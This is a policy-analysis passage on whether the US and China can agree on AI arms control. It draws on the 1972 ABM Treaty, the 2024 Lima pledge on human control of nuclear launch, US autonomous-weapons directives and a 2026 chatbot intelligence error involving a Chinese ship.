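American companies are similarly suspected of exaggerating the danger to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few rich companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models. Delangue, who warned the Council against fear-based stories about AI, also has an interest, since his company hosts open models. Bengio told ambassadors that he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt, but that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He is surely right about the facts, because the victim of the July attack was another company, which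 published its own account. Commercial motives are a better reason to be careful about remedies than to doubt what happened. An incident-reporting rule would embarrass OpenAI and Anthropic more than most of their competitors, while a licensing system could protect them from competition.

Chinese officials have another reason to be wary. Amodei told the Security Council that no nation could manage AI alone, but he has also called for democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. Although he may well mean both, officials who know of the second statement could see his verification proposals as an attempt to find out how far behind China is.

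## How did the superpowers come to limit missile defences in 1972?

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. The treaty stayed in force for almost thirty years. Missile defence was central to their rivalry, and leading Pentagon officials thought the United States could build a far better system than the Soviets. The treaty is therefore the strongest precedent for rivals restraining a technology they are competing over.

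### Why a defence could look like a threat

Many American arms control theorists came to think it was dangerous for a country to protect its people with interceptors, which are missiles that destroy incoming warheads in flight. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, discusses a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who worried that each side might attack in a crisis because it expected the other to. They wanted both sides to have weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, and they suggested banning defences that could shield an attacker from retaliation.

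Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them can intercept 100. If its rival launches them all, 900 get through and the defence makes little difference. But if the country with the defence strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, it can intercept the remaining 100.

The rival can restore its ability to retaliate by building more weapons. With 2,000 warheads, 200 would survive the first strike and 100 would get through. But it would have to build another 1,000 warheads for every further 100 interceptors. In reality it would have needed fewer, because interceptors often miss and submarines are much harder to destroy than missiles in silos.

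When Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, defended the treaty to Congress in June 1972, he likewise said that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons.

### Glassboro and the Senate

In June 1967 Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, the official American record, reports that Kosygin thought offensive weapons were the real cause of tension and would consider only limits that covered both offensive and defensive weapons. McNamara said he wanted to limit both too. Kosygin was also shocked that McNamara had described offensive weapons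 as cheaper than defensive ones, which Kosygin thought was a commercial way to look at the problem.

Two days later Kosygin raised a different objection. He saw little chance of progress on disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled, and he wanted to discuss those conflicts first. He was in effect arguing that arms control could not be separated from the rest of the rivalry. Moscow nevertheless agreed to talks the next year, while the war was still going on. Then in August 1968 Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson called off the announcement of the talks.

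Richard Nixon took office in 1969 wanting a missile defence. That March his administration proposed Safeguard, a system of twelve sites that would give American cities and missiles some protection from a Chinese or Soviet attack. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, reports that many defence officials saw Safeguard as a first step towards a more capable system.

Congress nearly stopped the Safeguard missile defence programme because many members worried about the arms race, the influence of weapons manufacturers and whether the system would work. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to halt it. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* points out that an amendment needs a majority, so this one had already failed when Vice President Spiro Agnew added his vote. Historians often write, incorrectly, that he saved the programme by breaking the tie. Congress paid for work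 on two sites, both next to missile fields.

### An offer the Americans regretted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each country's missile defences to its capital. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) suggests that Nixon and Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. But the Soviet negotiators liked the idea. The proposal did not fit the United States' own programme, which was building defences in North Dakota and Montana rather than around Washington, and Kissinger told a colleague in 1971 that he couldn't understand how it had happened.

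The Americans spent much of that year trying to improve the terms. In March they proposed four missile defence sites for themselves and one for the Soviet Union. A Soviet deputy minister asked sharp but good-natured questions, and his delegation held to the earlier offer. The Americans reduced their proposal to three sites against one, and then to two against one.

Meanwhile, Kissinger was negotiating secretly with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Soviets had wanted to deal with defences first and offensive weapons later. In May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise, under which they would negotiate an ABM agreement and a freeze on offensive missiles at the same time. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

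### The terms

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 a protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota, which Congress soon closed. The Soviet Union had more than 1,500 land-based missiles in the early 1970s, so 100 interceptors could do little against a full attack.

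Much of the detail in the treaty concerns radars. A missile defence needs large radars to track warheads and guide interceptors, and these take years to build. A country that secretly stockpiled interceptors could not protect itself without these radars. The treaty therefore limited the number of radars at each site. It also required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar in that position can warn of an attack but is badly placed to help defend the interior, and the other side can check its location by satellite.

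Both countries also promised not to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. They could keep testing fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each country monitored the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. This avoided a dispute over inspections like the one that had helped to defeat an earlier proposal for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce that ban, but Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the test-ban treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

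Officials from both countries met in a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss possible amendments and doubts about compliance. The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

### Why did they sign?

One explanation is that the defences were expensive and did not work well, so neither country gave up much. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff reported an estimate that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more missiles from a heavy Soviet attack than no defence would. The United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles to protect. The CIA noted in 1970 that the Soviets had scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they realised that a determined attacker could overwhelm the system. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear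 policy, Congress would not pay for a nationwide defence, and industry could not have built an effective one at any price.

This explains why the United States didn't build a nationwide missile defence, but not why it wanted a treaty, since Congress could have cut the funding without one.

A second explanation, from the political scientist Emanuel Adler, is based on learning. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits a community of American experts with creating the ideas behind nuclear arms control. Politicians adopted some of these ideas, which then spread to other countries, including the Soviet Union. Soviet statements fit this account fairly well. Kosygin resisted McNamara's reasoning in 1967, but by the end of 1969 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was worrying that missile defences were destabilising.

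The American side fits Schelling and Halperin's argument less well. They wanted each side to keep its ability to retaliate, which they thought would prevent a war. But in May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest, because it would make the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike. He feared that a president facing heavier retaliation might be less resolute in a crisis. Three years later he was defending the treaty in terms close to Schelling and Halperin's. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found their argument useful once Congress had left him with few alternatives.

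Maurer argues that some officials saw the treaty as a way to compete with the Soviet Union. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviets could build. Once they saw that Congress would not fund twelve sites, they wanted to hold the Soviets to whatever level Congress would allow. They and their allies also insisted on an exit clause and the right to keep testing, so that the United States could return to missile defence later. Supporters of a complete ban had pointed out that it would be easier to verify, since any test would be a violation, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating in order to keep their test programme.

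Maurer goes too far when he calls the American withdrawal thirty years later the "natural culmination" of the treaty's founding principles. Laird and Packard could not have known when the technology would mature, or that the Soviet Union would be gone by then. Burr's documents also show that in August 1971 Packard opposed the Joint Chiefs of Staff by supporting limits on futuristic defences. But Maurer argues convincingly that the treaty won support in Washington because it gave immediate limits to officials who thought missile defence was inherently dangerous, while those who wanted an American advantage expected to get it later.

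The three explanations are compatible. Because missile defences performed poorly, both governments gave up little by limiting them, and the experts' theory gave them a reason to think they would gain from the limit. The competitive motive matters most for the sceptics' fourth premise, that governments put their position relative to a rival above shared safety. Some American supporters of the treaty cared a great deal about relative position and backed it because they expected the United States to benefit more in the long run.

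### The race moves to warheads

The freeze on offensive missiles, known as the Interim Agreement, was meant to last five years. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* gives the ceilings as 1,054 land-based and 710 submarine-launched missiles for the United States, and 1,618 and 950 for the Soviet Union. Nixon accepted lower ceilings because the United States had more long-range bombers and better technology.

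The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was already deploying MIRVs, which are warheads that share a missile but strike separate targets. A country with 1,000 missiles could put three warheads on each, for a total of 3,000, without breaking the agreement. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* reports that the two countries added 12,000 warheads over the next decade.

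This was deliberate. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) records that Nixon and Kissinger had rejected a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), everyone involved knew that the number of warheads would rise sharply. Kissinger later said that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers mastered the technology, so the American lead was temporary and the danger to American silos grew.

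MIRVs were partly a way to get past missile defences, which the treaty had limited to almost nothing. According to the theory, this should have reduced the demand for more warheads. But both countries also wanted warheads to destroy each other's silos, and the treaty didn't change that.

### Krasnoyarsk and the American withdrawal

In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. The radar was far from any border and did not face outward, so the treaty prohibited it if it was meant to give early warning. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviets later dismantled it.

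The case shows both the strength and the weakness of satellite verification. The Soviets could not hide a building that large, and the rule about location made the violation fairly clear. But American satellites could not prove what the radar was for, and the Soviets did not admit the violation for six years.

The United States also tested the limits of the treaty. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. Two years later his administration adopted a "broad" interpretation of the treaty, under which it could develop and test defences based on new physical principles. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, thinks the US Senate did more than the Soviet Union to defeat this interpretation, because senators did not want a president to reinterpret treaties without their consent.

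In the 1990s the United States and Russia argued about which defences the treaty limited. It covered defences against long-range missiles but not shorter-range ones, and the best new systems might be able to stop both. In 1993 the Pentagon found that testing one of these, called THAAD, would break the treaty as people then understood it. The United States proposed allowing any system that had not been tested against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors to 3 kilometres a second. In January 1995, while they were still arguing, the United States declared that THAAD complied. Protocols signed in 1997 settled the rules for slower interceptors but not for faster ones.

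On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty, which ended six months later. His administration wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argues that it did not need to leave the treaty to build them. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors in North Dakota, and the United States has since deployed only 44, in Alaska and California, which would be no more effective than those allowed in North Dakota. But Bush also wanted to test defences at sea and in space, which the treaty banned.

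### Did the treaty depend on détente?

The treaty came as relations were generally improving, so it may not show that rivals can separate arms control from everything else. Its preamble mentions a desire to relax international tension. Nixon and Kissinger wanted "linkage", in which progress on arms would depend on Soviet help in Vietnam and elsewhere.

Attempts to link arms talks to other disputes mostly failed, and the negotiators carried on. On 8 May 1972, two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours where Soviet ships unloaded supplies for North Vietnam. Brezhnev still hosted him at the summit as planned. Kosygin had said in 1967 that arms talks were pointless during the Vietnam War, but his government signed an arms treaty during one of the war's fiercest periods.

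The treaty also outlived détente, which was over by the time the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both countries stayed in it through the early 1980s, when relations were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Relations were much better when the United States left, and Russia was helping it after the attacks of 11 September. The treaty ended because the United States changed its mind about the value of missile defence, not because of an unrelated dispute.

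This is good evidence that rivals can keep an agreement on a major weapon through a hostile period. It is weaker evidence that they can negotiate one, since the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks by more than a year. The treaty was also tied to other arms control. Until September 1987 the Soviets would not make deep cuts in offensive weapons unless the Americans accepted limits on missile defence.

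### How does AI compare?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats nuclear policy as a satisfactory template for AI and gives the ABM Treaty as an example. The treaty shows that great powers can limit a weapon they are competing over, but AI lacks most of the features that made it possible to limit missile defences.

Interceptors had no civilian value, so both governments saved money by not building them, whereas a government that limits AI may give up new medicines, higher productivity and tax revenue. Early-warning radars were the closest thing to a dual-use technology in 1972, because both countries needed them for a legitimate purpose. The negotiators restricted where these radars could stand and which way they could face. That method would not work for a data centre, because nobody could tell from its location or orientation what its chips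 were computing.

Private companies also built missile defences, but the government was their only customer, so the North Dakota site closed when Congress stopped paying for it. AI companies, by contrast, raise their own money and sell to the public. Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A president who wanted to stop only the race between the superpowers would have to restrain the companies as well. Daley expects that AI laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers would have to carry out much of any agreement, and each has its own secrets to protect.

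Data centres are about as easy to see from space as the radars were, but computing power is a less reliable guide to what an AI system can do. Negotiators in 1972 could count radars and launchers because their number largely determined how good a defence could be. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects models to keep improving under a cap on training compute, because developers would find better data and algorithms. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, developers could get eight times as much from the same compute after three years. This would repeat what happened with MIRVs, when the two countries limited missiles and then improved what each missile carried. Negotiators could lower the cap over time, but the argument over THAAD shows how hard it is to agree on new technical limits once one country has a system it wants to keep.

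The biggest difference between missile defences in 1972 and AI today is probably the expected payoff. Many experts in 1972 thought that missile defences would fail, while governments now expect a great deal from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) attribute growing American and Chinese investment in AI to its potential to amplify a state's power. The end of the ABM Treaty supports the sceptics of AI arms control on this point. The United States kept to the treaty while missile defences looked unpromising and withdrew when its leaders thought the defences had become worth building. Their belief mattered more than whether it was correct, since the defences still performed poorly twenty years later.

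An AI agreement would probably need a similar exit clause, but with a shorter notice period. Finke suggests four months, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the members could leave before it finished building the data centres to use them. But the clause would also let either superpower leave just as AI became most valuable and dangerous.

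In 1972 the superpowers could destroy each other, and they limited missile defences partly to keep it that way. It is unclear whether AI creates a similar mutual vulnerability. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that it does, because each country could sabotage the other's AI projects. Daley is more doubtful, because some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity, and a country hoping for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI would have no similar reason to hold back. He thinks the two countries might still agree to warn each other about large training runs if neither expected a small lead to last.

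Loss of control over AI is another candidate, but it is only partly similar. The superpowers wanted to keep their ability to retaliate, because it deterred attack. Neither the United States nor China has any reason to preserve the risk of an AI accident, so in that respect some AI safety measures should be easier to accept than the ABM Treaty was.

The United States and China are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, and AI could reduce that vulnerability by helping to find submarines or guide interceptors. The closest modern equivalent of the ABM Treaty would therefore be a limit on those uses of AI, not on AI as a whole. China would probably gain more from such a limit because it has the smaller arsenal, as the Soviet Union would have gained more if American missile defences had worked as well as Laird and Packard hoped. The limit would be much harder to verify than the ABM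 Treaty, because a satellite can photograph a radar but not the software that analyses its signals.

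## Why could Biden and Xi agree on human control over nuclear launch decisions?

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, neither government planned to give that decision to a machine, so neither lost any power by agreeing. The two governments did address an AI risk despite their rivalry, but the agreement is weak evidence that they would accept limits on AI they want to use.

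### What did they affirm?

After Biden and Xi met, their governments published separate accounts of the meeting rather than a joint text. The White House (2024) wrote that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It added that they had stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it responsibly.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts the next day. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but not the one on military AI. A few hours later, a ministry spokesperson released *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both sentences in nearly the same words as the American account.

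The sentence about nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also presented it to reporters as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine, according to a White House transcript (2024). Neither government defined human control or explained how it would maintain it.

Some later papers describe a much bigger agreement. Bucknall and colleagues write twice that Biden and Xi also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. None of the three official accounts contains that promise, which would have restrained both armed forces far more than the agreement to keep launch decisions under human control.

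### Launching a weapon and informing the decision

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links that leaders use to detect an attack, choose a response and send orders. AI could do much of this work without making the final decision.

| Task | A possible use of AI | Does the Lima wording exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Early warning** | Judging whether a signal is a missile or a false alarm | No |
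| **Intelligence** | Finding submarines or mobile launchers in sensor data | No |
| **Planning** | Suggesting targets and comparing possible responses | No |
| **Launch decision** | Ordering a launch without human approval | Yes |

The first three uses can matter as much as the last. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov could not order a launch himself, but his superiors relied on his report. If an AI system had been doing his job and judged wrongly, Soviet leaders would still have decided what to do next, as the Lima wording requires.

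Human control is only useful if people can tell when the machine is wrong. If leaders rejected nine in ten false alarms, requiring their approval would prevent 90 per cent of the mistaken launches that a fully automatic system would cause. If AI produced such convincing warnings, and left so little time, that leaders rejected only one in ten, requiring their approval would prevent 10 per cent.

AI might also make early warning safer. If a new system produced one false alarm for every twenty from the old one, leaders who believed every alarm would launch by mistake half as often as leaders who had believed one in ten of the old system's false alarms. A complete ban on AI in command and control could therefore do harm, and governments have reasons other than rivalry to avoid one.

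### Why had China held back?

The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022. In a paper for that year's review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some work on early warning and intelligence. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, urged China and Russia to make a similar statement. The Biden administration repeated the principle in a national security memo the month before the Lima meeting, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

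China was slow to endorse human control over nuclear weapons. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul, which covered the importance of human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document, although it had supported a more general statement at the previous summit in The Hague. When a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed between Seoul and Lima, he said he couldn't speak for China's decision-making.

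The Seoul document was also longer and covered much more of military AI, so China may have objected to something else in it. Chinese leaders may have preferred to make the promise in a meeting of two equals rather than sign a text that American allies had helped to write. The narrower wording could have helped too, because China is still building its early-warning system and might not want to promise anything about how that system will work. These explanations are guesses.

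China had also been avoiding nuclear talks in general. The first formal US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, apparently did not cover nuclear decisions. That July, China ended talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026). The dispute over Taiwan had halted a regular negotiation, but Xi still agreed to a single sentence in Lima four months later.

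The Lima agreement didn't make China more willing to accept other limits. A few weeks later, China was one of 15 countries that abstained on a UN resolution about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human approval (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

### Why did it cost so little?

Sullivan told reporters he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. A president or a Communist Party leader has an obvious reason not to, since he would be giving up the most important decision he could ever make. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says governments have found automatic launch relatively easy to disavow but have made no formal commitments.

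Neither country gave up a weapon or a plan at Lima, and both gained a little reassurance. Their gains were nearly equal, so by Grieco's formula even a government that cared intensely about relative power could accept the deal.

Both countries gave up a little by agreeing, because some people have wanted automatic retaliation. A country might want its missiles to launch even if an attack killed its leaders. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, though by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider a version using AI. China, with its smaller arsenal, might have more reason than the United States to want such a system. But submarines, mobile launchers and more missiles can also protect China's ability to retaliate, and it has been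 building all three.

An accidental nuclear launch would be terrible for both countries. If a faulty Chinese system launched missiles at the United States, Americans would die, and their government would probably retaliate. Each country therefore wants the other to keep humans in control, whatever it thinks of the other's intentions.

The two governments also didn't try to verify the agreement. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether a person has to approve a launch, and neither country would let the other's inspectors examine its command systems. Being unable to verify compliance would ruin most arms control agreements, but it hardly mattered at Lima because neither side had much to gain by cheating. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a secret attempt to arm cost 1 and had a one in five chance of success. Such an attempt is worth making only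 if the gain from success is more than 5, so a deal needs no monitoring when the gain is smaller.

### A first step or an easy promise?

The strongest reason to think the Lima agreement shows that AI risk can be separated from US–China competition is that Biden and Xi didn't have to settle their other disputes to reach it. At the same meeting, Xi told Biden that China's right to development was a red line and criticised American restrictions on technology. Biden defended the controls on advanced chips and complained about Chinese cyberattacks and support for Russia's arms industry. They also disagreed about Taiwan.

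Sullivan said the two countries had to "start somewhere". His larger worry was that two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about either. On this view, having a first agreement to build on mattered more than its content.

Sceptics can reply that the Lima agreement shows only that rivals will renounce what they don't want. McGuire made a similar point when he called nuclear launch "a class of one". Outsiders also cannot tell whether the two countries have kept the agreement.

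The sceptics have the better argument about limits that would require the two governments to give up a useful military technology. The Lima agreement was equally likely whether or not they would ever accept such limits, so it isn't evidence either way. It does count against the cruder sceptical claim that Washington and Beijing can't agree on anything about AI until they settle their other disputes.

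The promise can still be useful even though it was easy to make. An American or Chinese officer who proposed automatic nuclear retaliation in a future crisis would have to explain why the country should break its leader's word. The promise might also reassure the other side, though probably not much without verification.

Extending the Lima promise to early warning would be harder, because most of what made the original agreement easy would no longer apply. The United States has decades more experience than China with warning satellites, so the same limit on AI could affect the two countries differently. Both might want AI to analyse signals faster, and each would have reason to cheat. To check a limit properly, inspectors would need to see some of the most secret software either country has.

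### What has happened since Lima?

Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurances that President-elect Donald Trump would carry out the agreement. The defence act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. Congress had not passed a stricter bill from 2023, which would have barred the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control.

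On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution that, according to the United Nations, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. 118 states voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States voted against it. RSIS, a Singapore research school, reports that every nuclear-weapon state, including China, either opposed it or abstained.

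These votes don't mean that the nuclear powers want to automate launches. The resolution is much broader than the Lima agreement because it covers whole command systems. Its text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position few nuclear powers like to endorse. Britain and France withheld their support even though they had made their own broad promise in 2022.

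The two countries did differ on a more general UN resolution about military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation feared the resolution was a first step towards centralised global control of a critical technology. Trump's government seems to object more to the UN making rules about AI than to human control.

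Trump and Xi returned to the idea when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He said this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he said American labs had to keep their lead. That week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. As in Lima, the two countries agreed on human control while still in dispute over hardware.

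Bessent's description goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not mention AI or human control. They set no date for the dialogue, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

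Neither government has publicly dropped the Lima promise, and Bessent says the two leaders have extended it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. It may require them to give up as little as the Lima promise did. Leaders already decide whether to begin a major military operation, and if the understanding covers only that decision, an army could still send out thousands of drones that choose their own targets. If both governments instead required a person to approve every strike, they would give up something that many officers want, and each would worry about whether the other was complying.

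Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than about most other kinds of arms control. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and that negotiators could refer to commercial testing standards, which are partly public, instead of exposing secret programmes. Common tests might help each country make its own warning systems more reliable, but Beijing could not use them to find out which software an American command post was actually running, or how far its officers trusted it.

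## Which safety measures do militaries want regardless of rivalry?

In October 1944 the American submarine Tang fired a torpedo at a Japanese ship. The torpedo circled back and sank the Tang, killing 78 of its crew. A device to stop torpedoes from circling back was worth having whatever the Japanese navy did, and the Americans could install one without anyone else's agreement.

Military commanders want AI systems that do what their operators expect, stop when told to, and resist an enemy's attempts to deceive them. A government can therefore adopt some safety measures out of self-interest, regardless of what its rival does in return. But competition affects how thoroughly armed forces apply these measures, and some of the measures also make weapons more effective.

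### What do American rules require?

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updated a 2012 directive. It covers weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human involvement, as well as weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or accidental attacks. The causes it listed included coding errors, human mistakes and enemy cyberattacks.

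The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Such testing is slow because the worst failures are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If developers then change the software, testers have to repeat at least some of the trials. The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

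The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies, so a person does not have to approve every attack, though many people think the directive requires this. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the captain might decide when to switch on an automatic defence and then let it fire without approving each shot.

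Weapons must also stay within the time and area that their commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask an operator what to do. This can conflict with the need to resist enemy interference. Recall orders usually travel by radio, so an enemy might jam them or send false ones. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to jamming by using drones that can steer themselves for the last part of an attack. A time limit built into the weapon works without a radio link, but it doesn't let a commander call off an attack partway through.

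The directive also calls for protection against tampering and for operators who understand the system they are using. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as a missile. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms. When enemy missiles are rare, a large share of alarms can be false even if the system seldom makes mistakes. Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft and ten enemy missiles fly past a battery that detects every missile and mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. Ten of its twenty alarms would be for friendly aircraft.

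A little training may not be enough to keep people from trusting AI too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew the most were better at judging when to rely on it.

Mistakes like these can happen without AI. In December 2024 the crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser's captain lost his command the next month. Officers can expect errors like this to hurt their careers even if the enemy doesn't exploit them, so they have a strong personal reason to want weapons that can tell friend from foe.

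On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new version is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, and commanders remain personally accountable. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

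Critics of the rewritten directive have also appealed to military self-interest. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth questions, which the senator's office published. Gallego asked how the directive would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility that an adversary would deliberately cause an accident with an American autonomous weapon so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace. In the letter itself (Gallego, 2026), he asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

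### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

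Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN also did not say where the ship was going. Claims that the supposed nuclear parts were bound for Iran therefore go beyond CNN's report.

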